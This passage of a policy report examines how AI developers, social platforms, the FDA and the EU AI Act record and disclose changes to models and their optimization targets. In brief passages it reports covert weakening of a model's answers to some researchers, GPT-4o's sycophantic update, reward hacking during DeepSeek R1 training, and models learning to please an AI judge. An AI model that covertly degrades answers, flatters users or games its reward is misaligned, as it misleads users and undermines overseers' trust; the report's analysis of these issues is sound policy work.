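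The overall figure is small, but the effect on a few customers could have been large. If the affected organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30 per cent of their requests would have got a weakened answer (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but a research group could still have lost days to bad advice without knowing why.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several critics of the limits. Nathan Lambert, who helped devise Reward Reports, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic could still use its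 best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

Anthropic reversed the secrecy within about a day. In a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses. It said hidden safeguards could be narrower and would wrongly block fewer people, which let it ship sooner. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It said it would now send flagged requests in its apps to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice each time, and give software developers a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop these refusals entirely.

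Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the system card, which is where its critics learned of it. But users could not learn from a general warning in a long document that a particular answer had been weakened. Some changes need a notice in the product as well as an entry in a log.

The 11 June changelog entry lists the sections Anthropic rewrote but does not reproduce the old paragraph. Readers who want the policy's wording from 9 June have to rely on copies such as Willison's. Keeping each dated version of the card online would solve this at almost no cost.

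### Published system prompts

Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since August 2024, when it promised to keep them up to date (Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). It also keeps old versions, so readers can compare, for example, the October 2025 and January 2026 prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Willison built a tool that turns these pages into a history of edits. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), he used it to compare the prompts for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The new prompt tells Claude not to reproduce song lyrics, even when users paste them in line by line and say they wrote them. Two music publishers had just sued Anthropic, and Willison doubted that this was a coincidence. The new prompt also drops rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as one against inviting them to keep talking. Anthropic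 may have moved that guidance into training or decided it was unnecessary, but readers can't tell which from the prompt alone.

Anthropic publishes the text of its prompts without reasons, and it leaves some of the text out. It publishes one core version of the prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending an abusive conversation that were not in the published prompt. When asked, the model said the rules came from a separate block of instructions. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but Anthropic confirms on its page that other chats use different prompts. The published collection also excludes the prompts for Claude Code, where a prompt edit lowered quality in April 2026.

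xAI has published Grok's prompts on GitHub since the unauthorised edit of May 2025. OpenAI sometimes announces a prompt change in its release notes, as it did for GPT-5.2's personality in January 2026, but the entry describes the intended tone and does not include the new wording.

### Documents on intended behaviour

The Model Spec and Claude's constitution come closer to describing an optimization target, because they state what each developer wants from its models. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly and summarised the changes each time. In September 2025, for example, it changed some rules so that no instruction given in a conversation can override them. On 29 October 2026, as Releasebot recorded, it reorganised the document around five values, including honesty, care and doing what people intend. It also removed most of the detailed style guidance.

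OpenAI considers whether answers follow the Model Spec when it chooses reward signals, so a revision may eventually change what its training rewards. The release notes don't say when a revision starts to influence training or which models it has affected. Training can also change before the Model Spec does, so the date of a revision is not a reliable guide to when behaviour changed. OpenAI announced GPT-5 Instant's new training on distress on 3 October 2025 and added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance to the Model Spec on 27 October.

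Anthropic published a new constitution on 21 January 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), it replaced the original of May 2023 partly because Claude had struggled to apply its instructions to new situations. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses the document directly in training, both to produce training data and to rank responses. Ranking responses is one way to produce a reward signal, so Anthropic has in effect published part of the instructions for a grader. It has not published how heavily that ranking is weighted relative to other signals, such as whether code runs.

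### Google, xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

Google publishes model cards and safety reports for its Gemini models, though not always at launch. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published the first model card for it on 16 April. In May it redirected the dated preview name for the March version to a newer model and told software developers that they didn't need to do anything. Some of them had chosen the dated name because they expected it to keep pointing to the March version. More recently, the safety report on Gemini 4 Argon disclosed a reward error that accidentally penalized a model's reasoning in a small experiment.

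xAI has been open about an update that it at first kept quiet. In November 2025 it gave early versions of Grok 4.1 to a growing share of users for two weeks, then described this "silent rollout" when it announced the model. It also said that it had used reasoning models as graders to improve style and personality. That is more than most release notes contain, but it leaves out what the graders looked for.

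Meta let people download the weights of its Llama models and published a model card for each version. A downloaded copy doesn't change until its owner replaces it, so people who run the model on their own computers don't face silent updates.

The Chinese company DeepSeek also releases weights, and it has published far more about rewards. Its 2025 paper on the reasoning model R1 describes rewards for correct answers, for the right format and for keeping the reasoning in one language. The language reward slightly lowered test scores, but DeepSeek kept it because people found the results easier to read. In a final stage of 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only for the last 400 because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. The paper thus records a signal, a change in its use and the reason for the change, much as a log of optimization targets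 would. DeepSeek's notes on later updates are shorter. The change log for the May 2025 version of R1 listed better test scores and fewer invented facts but did not describe the rewards used to achieve them.

### How recommender platforms report what they rank for

Social media companies were constantly retraining their recommender systems years before anyone did this with chatbots. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act now requires online platforms to state the main parameters of these systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also tell users about significant changes to the terms.

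A platform can satisfy much of this with a sentence such as "we consider how likely you are to like, share or reply to a post". The sentence remains true if engineers double the weight on replies, so the terms may stay the same while the optimization target changes. Meta published more detail in 2023, in 22 system cards on how Facebook and Instagram rank content, but these were also written explanations without weights.

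In spring 2023, X, then called Twitter, released much of its recommendation code, including the weights in its formula for scoring posts. The formula multiplied the predicted probability of each reaction by a weight and added up the results. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. A post with a 20 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a reply would score 0.1 + 0.135 = 0.235 from those two reactions. Adding a 0.1 per cent chance of a report would lower the total to −0.134.

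Twitter dated the list 5 April 2023 and warned that it could adjust the weights at any time. It said it had first set them so that each reaction contributed about equally on average, and had later tuned them to improve "platform metrics", which it did not name. The list therefore described the optimization target with unusual precision, but only as of that date.

In January 2026, X published the code of a new system built on the same technology as Grok. The formula still added up weighted probabilities, but X left out the file with the weights. Readers could see which reactions the system counted, but not whether a reply still had 27 times the weight of a like.

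## How do medical device regulators approve changes in advance?

A company that sells software for reading X-rays in the United States cannot retrain it as freely as OpenAI retrains a chatbot. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device based on tests of one version. If the manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally has to apply again before selling the new version.

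The type of application depends on the device. For most devices that need FDA's permission, the manufacturer files a 510(k), which argues that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A new type of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo process. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, and the rule on later changes to them is stricter.

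These rules suit products that change every few years. A manufacturer that retrained its model every month might have to file twelve applications a year. FDA allows about 90 days to review a 510(k), so it would still be reviewing January's model when the manufacturer had finished March's. IMDRF (2025), a forum of medical device regulators from several countries, warned that such delays can keep important software updates from patients.

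### Approving the plan instead of each change

In 2019 FDA proposed that manufacturers describe future changes in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) as part of their original application. If FDA accepted the plan, they could make those changes later without applying again. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022. FDA then published detailed guidance for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current version in August 2025. That version, as described in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), has the same three parts and six example devices as the 2024 version.

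The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), that plans are optional. They also said that a plan applies to the version of the device it was authorised with, so a manufacturer that makes a significant change outside the plan has to establish the plan again for the new version.

Other countries are also moving towards such plans. In October 2023 FDA, Health Canada and Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency jointly published five principles for them. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, supported by evidence, transparent, and written with the product's whole life in mind. The principles are too general to settle whether a particular change is acceptable. In August 2026 IMDRF finalised a longer document on how regulators can adopt plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt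 PCCPs*. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for changes planned in advance.

### What goes into a plan

In the first part, the description of modifications, FDA wants a limited number of specific, testable changes, with a reason for each. A manufacturer might plan to improve accuracy by retraining on more data of the same kind, to accept images from another maker's scanner, or to improve results for a subgroup of the patients the device already serves. All changes must stay within the device's intended use.

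The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device and whether people or software will make the changes. FDA will consider automatic updates, including continuous learning, but treats them as more complex. It suggests that manufacturers limit what the software may change and discuss their plans for automatic updates with FDA before applying.

Updates may also differ between hospitals or between patients. The manufacturer then has to explain which local conditions justify a different model. Local updates could make a device more accurate at each hospital, but hospitals that bought the same product would then have different versions of it, so the labelling has to cover site-specific changes.

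The second part, the modification protocol, describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four components:

| Component | What the manufacturer sets out |
|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, how well they represent the patients, who decides the correct answers, and how test data stay hidden from developers |
| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change and why, and what will start a round of retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or a sign of drift |
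| Performance evaluation | The design of the tests, the measures, the statistical methods and the pass marks |
| Update procedures | How the update reaches devices, what users will learn about it, how the manufacturer will monitor it, and when it will roll the update back |

In its questions about retraining, FDA includes the loss function among the parts of a model that may change. A loss function is a number that training is meant to reduce, so a manufacturer planning to replace one would describe the new target and the reasons for it before adopting it. None of the chatbot release notes of 2025 and 2026 contain that much information. However, the public may never see the description, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of the published summary.

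To catch a slow decline in performance, a problem that also affects frequently updated coding agents, FDA wants manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the last version. Similarly, a competitor that uses an updated device as its predicate must compare its product with the version FDA originally authorised, unless FDA has since cleared the updated one.

The other problem is that repeated testing makes it more likely that a version will pass by luck. Suppose a manufacturer trains 20 versions that are no improvement, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. FDA therefore asks manufacturers how they will limit what developers learn about test data that they reuse. If a version fails, the manufacturer must record the failure and drop the change. It may repeat the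 test only if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, including bias, and explains how the tests in the protocol control those risks. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o shows why this matters, since each of its adjustments had looked beneficial alone.

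### What users learn, and who keeps the records

FDA recommends that the labelling tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may change how it performs. After an update, the manufacturer should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should not mention changes it has not yet made, because a doctor might rely on them. A new version or model also needs a new unique device identifier, the code by which hospitals and regulators track a product.

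FDA also asks whether users will see the version number when they read a result, and whether they can decline an update. It asks whether the manufacturer will run old patient data through the new model and tell patients if the results differ in a way that matters. For example, a patient whose scan was classified as normal in March might want to know that the June version would have flagged it.

The full record of each update stays with the manufacturer, in its required quality system files. If the manufacturer later applies to make some other change to the device, it should give FDA a summary of the updates made under the plan. Between applications, FDA mostly relies on the manufacturer to follow the plan. But a device that departs from its plan generally becomes "adulterated and misbranded" in law, which makes selling it illegal and allows FDA to seek its seizure. Breaking OpenAI's promise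 to announce every update to ChatGPT's models carried no such legal penalties.

### A patient monitor under the plan

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must have a significantly lower rate of false alarms, and its sensitivity, the share of real episodes it detects, may not fall more than a fixed margin below the original device's.

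FDA gives no figures, so suppose that the original device detects 90 per cent of episodes and that the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer tests the retrained model on 1,000 episodes, and it detects 895, or 89.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 87.6 to 91.4 per cent. The lower end is above the limit of 87 per cent, so the model passes on sensitivity. If it had detected 179 of 200 episodes, also 89.5 per cent, the interval would run from about 85 to 94 per cent and the model would fail. This rule prevents a manufacturer from getting a change approved by testing too few patients to detect the harm.

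If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, files the results and releases the new model without applying to FDA.

In a second scenario, ordinary retraining leaves both measures unchanged but unintentionally gives the model the ability to predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer notices this and wants to advertise it, but has to file a new application because the plan does not mention prediction or include a method for testing it.

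FDA sets similar limits in its other examples. The manufacturer of a program that assesses skin lesions may extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard. It needs a new application to extend the program to thermal cameras, or to sell it directly to patients, who would face risks that the plan didn't consider. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes exactly the change it had planned, but has to use a different method of establishing the correct answers. This also requires a new application, as do most changes to the plan itself.

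### How many devices have a plan?

Most manufacturers have not used the option. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent, had plans. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology, and 17 came from American manufacturers. The share among all AI devices in use is probably lower, because many are older than the guidance. FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*.

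In the same study of 2024 devices, the public summaries for only 73 of the 168 devices reported the sex of the patients in the data, and only 26 reported their race or ethnicity. These omissions make later updates harder for outsiders to judge. For example, if a summary omits the number of women in the original test, a reader cannot tell whether a retrained model has been tested on more or fewer women.

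Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring, was updated under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the retrained version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing, and the manufacturer checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular subgroups.

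Fibresolve is a "locked" device, meaning its model stays fixed until the manufacturer replaces it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports that most authorised AI devices use fixed algorithms. There is no well-known example of a cleared device that learns continuously from its own patients, although FDA's guidance does not rule one out. So far, plans have made it easier to replace one fixed model with another.

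### Can anyone plan for the changes that matter?

The main objection to these plans is that they cover only changes that someone foresaw and could limit with a test. Updates that cause trouble often have effects nobody expected. For example, a retrained patient monitor might pass its tests for false alarms and sensitivity but sound real alarms two minutes later than before. Testing would reveal the delay only if someone had thought to measure it.

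Supporters can reply that the plan was never meant to cover unforeseen changes, which still go through ordinary review, and that it gets routine improvements to patients sooner. Surgeons make this case in the white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, which warns that without plans, applications for approval could delay useful updates. The protocol also requires the manufacturer to check that features it did not mean to change still work, and should include monitoring after release and conditions for a rollback.

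The reply is convincing for a device like Fibresolve, where the task stays the same and the manufacturer adds data, but much weaker for systems that choose their own improvements. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls the plan the "regulatory hinge" for every kind of adaptation, from ordinary fine-tuning to self-evolving medical agents. That seems too hopeful, because FDA wants a short list of specific changes before the device goes on sale. The developer of a self-evolving agent cannot write that list, since the agent chooses what to learn later, and could at best set limits on the results.

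A plan also depends on the quality of its tests, and developers increasingly use language models as judges to grade medical answers and choose between versions of a model. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that FDA's guidance sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be. If the same judge helped to train the model, the model may have learned to produce whatever the judge scores highly, much as GPT-4o learned to please its users. The paper proposes that whenever a judge selects an update, the manufacturer should also document an independent clinical evaluation. This is a sensible precaution, though much of the evidence that these judges grade medical answers poorly is still preliminary.

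### Would this work for a general chatbot?

FDA has begun to consider devices built on generative AI, the kind of AI behind chatbots. As of September 2026, no device on the market used it in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. FDA (2026) published a discussion paper in August 2026 and asked for comments. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, stresses that the paper is not guidance and counts 26 questions in it. FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

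According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, FDA's discussion paper recognises that it can be hard to say where a generative AI device's intended use ends. FDA tentatively proposes an approach based on how doctors are trained, as they also have to handle cases that no examiner has listed. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* describes a "competency assessment" that would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. After a change, the manufacturer would retest the same capabilities, and a PCCP could be one way to arrange this, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*.

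Many of these devices would run on a model from another company, and the manufacturer might not know when or how that company had changed it. FDA has raised the possibility of a file through which the model's developer would give information directly to FDA. The file would not authorise the model for any medical purpose, and the device manufacturer would still have to show that its own product was safe (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). A manufacturer that relies on another company's model would be unwise to build on a movable alias, a model name that the developer can point to a new version.

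Changes to a general chatbot are even harder to approve in advance, because people use it for homework, code, legal letters and marriage advice. The patient monitor's intended use determines which errors matter and how far the manufacturer may increase one kind to reduce another. OpenAI has no comparable basis for deciding whether an update is an improvement if it makes the chatbot better at writing code but slightly worse at giving advice on grief.

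Adding more tests does not remove the difficulty. Suppose a chatbot's plan had 500 tests, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of failing a harmless update. The chance that a harmless update would fail at least one test is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent, so the developer would have to allow some failures and decide in advance which ones. The tests could still miss the behaviour that mattered, just as a plan built on the tests OpenAI used in April 2025 would have allowed the release of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

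Some parts of FDA's approach would work for a chatbot without an intended use, including the comparison with the original version, the record of failed tests and the conditions for a rollback. The developer could write a plan for one narrow kind of change. For example, the plan might let engineers raise the weight of user ratings from 10 to 15 per cent without further approval, as long as the model did not endorse users' mistakes more often than the original version. Any larger increase, or any new reward signal, would need a separate decision.

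## When does a change to a high-risk system trigger new duties under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act, which covers far more than medical devices, also lets companies plan changes in advance. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can describe future updates when it first assesses the software, then make them without assessing it again. FDA has to accept an American device maker's plan, but the Act doesn't require outside approval for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

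### High-risk systems and how companies assess them

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. The Act's Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including education, employment, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a surgical robot, that EU safety law already regulates and that needs an outside assessment before sale.

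A CV-ranking tool built on ChatGPT's model would be on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Having many users or changing often does not put ChatGPT, Cursor's Composer or TikTok's recommender on that list. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market is the provider, and an organisation that uses it is a deployer.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For many regulated products, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a government) checks the evidence. Among the high-risk uses listed in the Act, only biometric systems such as face recognition currently involve notified bodies, according to the European Parliament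 and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The vendor of a hiring tool therefore assesses its own product, signs a declaration of compliance, and registers the product in an EU database.

### When the rules start to apply

The amending regulation postponed the requirements for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One reason was that providers lacked technical standards to follow. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

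A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design undergoes "significant changes". The exemption also covers new copies of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Suppose one vendor launches a hiring tool in November 2027 and a competitor launches a similar one in January 2028. Only the competitor needs a conformity assessment. The earlier vendor can keep selling its tool to private companies for years if it does not significantly change the design, so it has a reason to postpone improvements or describe them as insignificant. The amending regulation does not define a significant change. Monthly retraining toward the same optimization target may not alter a system's "design", but a new target looks much more like a design change.

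### What counts as a substantial modification?

Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system that has already been assessed undergoes a "substantial modification", even if the system stays with its current deployer. Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose for which it was assessed.

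The word "affects" is vague. Retraining that raises a tool's accuracy from 90 to 92 per cent affects how well it meets the accuracy requirement, but it would be absurd to require a new assessment for that alone. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, is even broader, covering any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves.

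Daniel Schnurr, a professor of information systems at the University of Regensburg, draws on older product law in CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a Brussels think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. Schnurr alone is responsible for the paper's views, but companies like these would probably benefit from a narrow definition.

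Under the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. Software updates are treated as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. On this reading, the gain in accuracy would not count as a substantial change unless some group became worse off. The Blue Guide also lets companies doing a new assessment skip tests of anything the change did not affect.

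A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then help the new one. The 2026 amendments specify that this help includes handing over technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing.

### The exemption for planned changes

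Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release if the provider determined the changes at the initial assessment and described them in its technical documentation. Recital 128 describes this learning as automatic adaptation, which fits online learning well. A tool that engineers retrain every quarter may not "continue to learn" in that sense. But the definition of substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the initial assessment, so planned retraining should be exempt too.

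The results also have to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, as Schnurr points out. To catch a slow decline, the provider should compare each version with the one it originally assessed, as the FDA wants device makers to do.

The 2026 amendments left both the definition and the exemption unchanged. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification but sets no deadline. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published them, even in draft. The draft guidelines it released in May cover which systems are high-risk, and further guidelines are to follow, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Providers of hiring tools now have less than a year to prepare.

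Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should include lists of changes that do and do not count, and a typology of where changes occur:

| Where the change occurs | Schnurr's examples | A possible case in a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Fine-tuning on different data, training on new human feedback | Retraining on last year's applications |
| The surrounding system | New tools, data sources or system prompts | Adding attendance records |
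| Safeguards | New filters or safety thresholds | Removing a filter that hides applicants' ages |
| The organisation | Changes to human oversight or to who is responsible for monitoring | Letting the tool reject people without a recruiter's review |

The last row is useful because the risk to applicants rises sharply even though the software stays the same. Engineers keeping a record would probably leave this change out.

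The Commission can use the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, as a model because it has a very similar definition of "substantial modification". Schnurr recommends checking, as in the draft guidance on that law, whether an update makes new kinds of attack possible or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. The Commission has since released practical guidance (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

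### Feedback loops, logs and monitoring

Some duties apply whether or not a change is substantial. Under Article 15(4), providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must mitigate any such feedback loops.

Suppose a hiring tool learns from the job performance of the people its customers hire. If it underrates applicants who took a career break, few of them will be hired, so there will be little data to correct the error. To address this, the vendor could ask recruiters to judge a random sample of applications without seeing the tool's ranking, and train the tool on those judgements as well.

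This duty covers only part of what Gilbert and colleagues wanted designers to track. If applicants learn which phrases improve their results with the tool and fill their CVs with those phrases, the tool has changed its own inputs, but not obviously through a biased output.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, to help people identify situations that may lead to a risk or to a substantial modification. Unless each entry includes the versions of the model and the settings, a log may show that applicants' average scores jumped on 3 March without showing what changed that day. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, but keeping them only that long makes it impossible to examine a decline that took two years.

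Article 72 also requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release, following a written monitoring plan. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for these plans. The amended version requires only guidance with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for listed uses apply.

### A hiring tool that keeps changing

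Schnurr imagines a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department starts using it to choose employees for promotion, gives it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the initial assessment did not cover these changes, they are likely to count as a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system.

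The everyday variants are harder to judge, and Schnurr mostly leaves them open. In one, the retailer extends the tool to all its vacancies, from cashiers to accountants. The tool is still used for recruitment, but the vendor had assessed it against a profile for shop jobs. Whether the purpose has changed depends largely on how the vendor worded the original purpose.

In another variant, the HR department periodically retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications. Even if the vendor planned for this, the retrained tool has to stay within the vendor's limits. Suppose the plan allows a gap of at most four percentage points between the shares of qualified men and qualified women that the tool shortlists. Retraining raises the share from 80 to 84 per cent for men and from 78 to 79 per cent for women. Both groups do better, but the gap has grown from two points to five, so the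 plan does not cover the new version. The retailer should go back to the old version until someone has fixed the problem or carried out a new assessment.

The HR department can also change the ranking without retraining the model, by adjusting the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page. Suppose experience counts for 80 per cent of the score and weekend availability for 20. An applicant with 90 points for experience and 30 for availability scores 78. If the two count equally, the same applicant scores 60 and misses a cut-off of 70. This change would be especially likely to disadvantage people who look after children or keep a weekly day of rest for religious reasons.

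The vendor could hardly deny foreseeing that customers would use its own settings page, but it may not have tested the changes they can make there. A careful vendor would test the whole range of weights the page allows and block any combination that fails. If the vendor tested only the default weights, the retailer could move outside the assessed range without knowing it, and might even become the provider.

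The variant most likely to need a new assessment is the one in which the vendor replaces the general-purpose model underneath the tool and the tool's accuracy changes significantly. If a new operating system can be a substantial modification, a new model certainly can. The vendor could avoid a new assessment by planning for replacements and specifying the tests that each new model must pass. It also needs to pin the model version, because the definition of substantial modification doesn't require the provider to have made the change itself. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider and its suppliers on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the vendor could use that agreement to insist on notice of new versions.

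Testing a new version can also raise the question of whether new duties apply. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, real-world testing follows a separate procedure that requires a registered plan and the consent of the people involved. Schnurr notes that an A/B test inside a live service might count as deploying the modified system. If so, the vendor would need a new assessment before it could use the test to find out whether the change was an improvement.

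### A permitted update that makes another system worse

In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that estimate when it suggests doses of anaesthetic. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sounds an alarm sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

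The maker of System A recalibrates its model on more recent patients, which improves its estimates for elderly people. The maker had planned this update, so the system needs no new assessment. Nobody has modified Systems B, C and D.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that A used to rate 300 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk but now rates only 200 that way because it no longer overestimates the danger to older people. The other 100 patients now get C's looser alarm settings, and ten of them deteriorate after surgery. If the tight settings catch nine in ten such cases and the loose ones catch seven, C will fail to give a timely alarm for three of these patients instead of one, even though A has become more accurate.

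No single vendor has made a substantial modification, so the rule on new assessments does not apply. Article 72 is more useful because it requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The maker of System C could have seen the share of high-risk patients fall from 30 to 20 per cent and treated this as an update trigger. But, as Schnurr observes, the Act has few rules on how companies in such a chain should tell each other about changes. The hospital may be the only party that knows how the four systems are connected. It would be sensible for the hospital to require each vendor to give notice of changes, and to retest the whole chain after any update.

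### When the use changes and the system does not

A general chatbot has no assessed purpose to compare with its current use. If a company builds a CV-ranking tool on top of one, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not changed the chatbot's model.

The law is less clear when a company gives all its staff a general assistant and people in HR begin using it to summarise CVs, then to compare candidates, without anyone having decided to deploy a hiring tool. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary chatbot users into providers. Treating them as providers would be excessive for an occasional summary, but if recruiters routinely follow the assistant's comparisons, applicants face much the same risks as they would from a purpose-built tool. Agents make the problem worse because they might start ranking candidates as one step in a larger task without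 being told to.

### Will providers plan for everything?

Providers choose how broadly to write the initial assessment. Planned changes do not require a new assessment, so providers have an incentive to include as many as possible. A provider might write that it "may retrain the model, replace its components and adjust its scoring to maintain performance", and then treat every later update as planned.

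The Act contains some protection against this. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to include a "detailed description" of the planned changes and of the measures that will keep the system compliant. It also requires signed and dated test reports, including reports on the planned changes. The vague sentence above would satisfy neither requirement. If an authority later rejected the plan, the vendor might find that it had made years of substantial modifications without assessing any of them.

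That threat is limited because the vendor of a hiring tool assesses its own plan, and an authority may not read the plan until something has gone wrong.

A broad assessment can still benefit both applicants and customers if the testing is equally broad. A vendor that tests its tool on twenty kinds of job and across the full range of scoring weights does more to protect applicants than one that tests a single configuration, and its customers are less likely to become providers by accident. Broad wording is risky when the tests are narrow, so the Commission's guidelines should require a measurable limit and a test for every planned change.

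Schnurr wants routine updates to be exempt from new duties so that providers are not afraid to improve their systems. To prevent abuse, the paper suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check on whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' burden. The burden should be modest if the check consists of rerunning the original tests on the current version. Without such a check, a provider could replace most of a system in a few years through updates that each seemed too small to matter.

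### Does the Act require a record of the optimization target?

Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state "what the system is designed to optimise for", how much each of its parameters matters, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices. The documentation must also describe relevant changes that the provider makes during the system's lifecycle. Article 11 requires providers to keep the documentation up to date, so a provider that changed a system's optimization target should have to record the new one, at least in outline.

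These provisions come close to requiring a change log of optimization targets, but they leave gaps. The "parameters" might be the weights of the reward signals, or only the inputs that influence a score. "We optimise for the quality of hires" might pass as a description, although an inspector could not learn from it whether quality meant good performance reviews or staying in the job for a year. The Act does not define which changes are "relevant", and no item explicitly requires the provider to state what it expected from a change and what then happened. Schnurr's typology would not fill the gap, because it includes training on new feedback but not a change in how much existing feedback counts.

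The history covers only changes the provider makes. If the retailer's HR department raised the weight of weekend availability from 20 to 50 per cent, the vendor would not have to list this in its file, even though the new weight changed who got interviews. The amended Act also lets small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, supply the documentation on a simplified form that the Commission must draw up. If that form leaves out what the system optimises for, many vendors of hiring tools may never have to write it down.

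## What must developers of frontier models disclose when a model changes?

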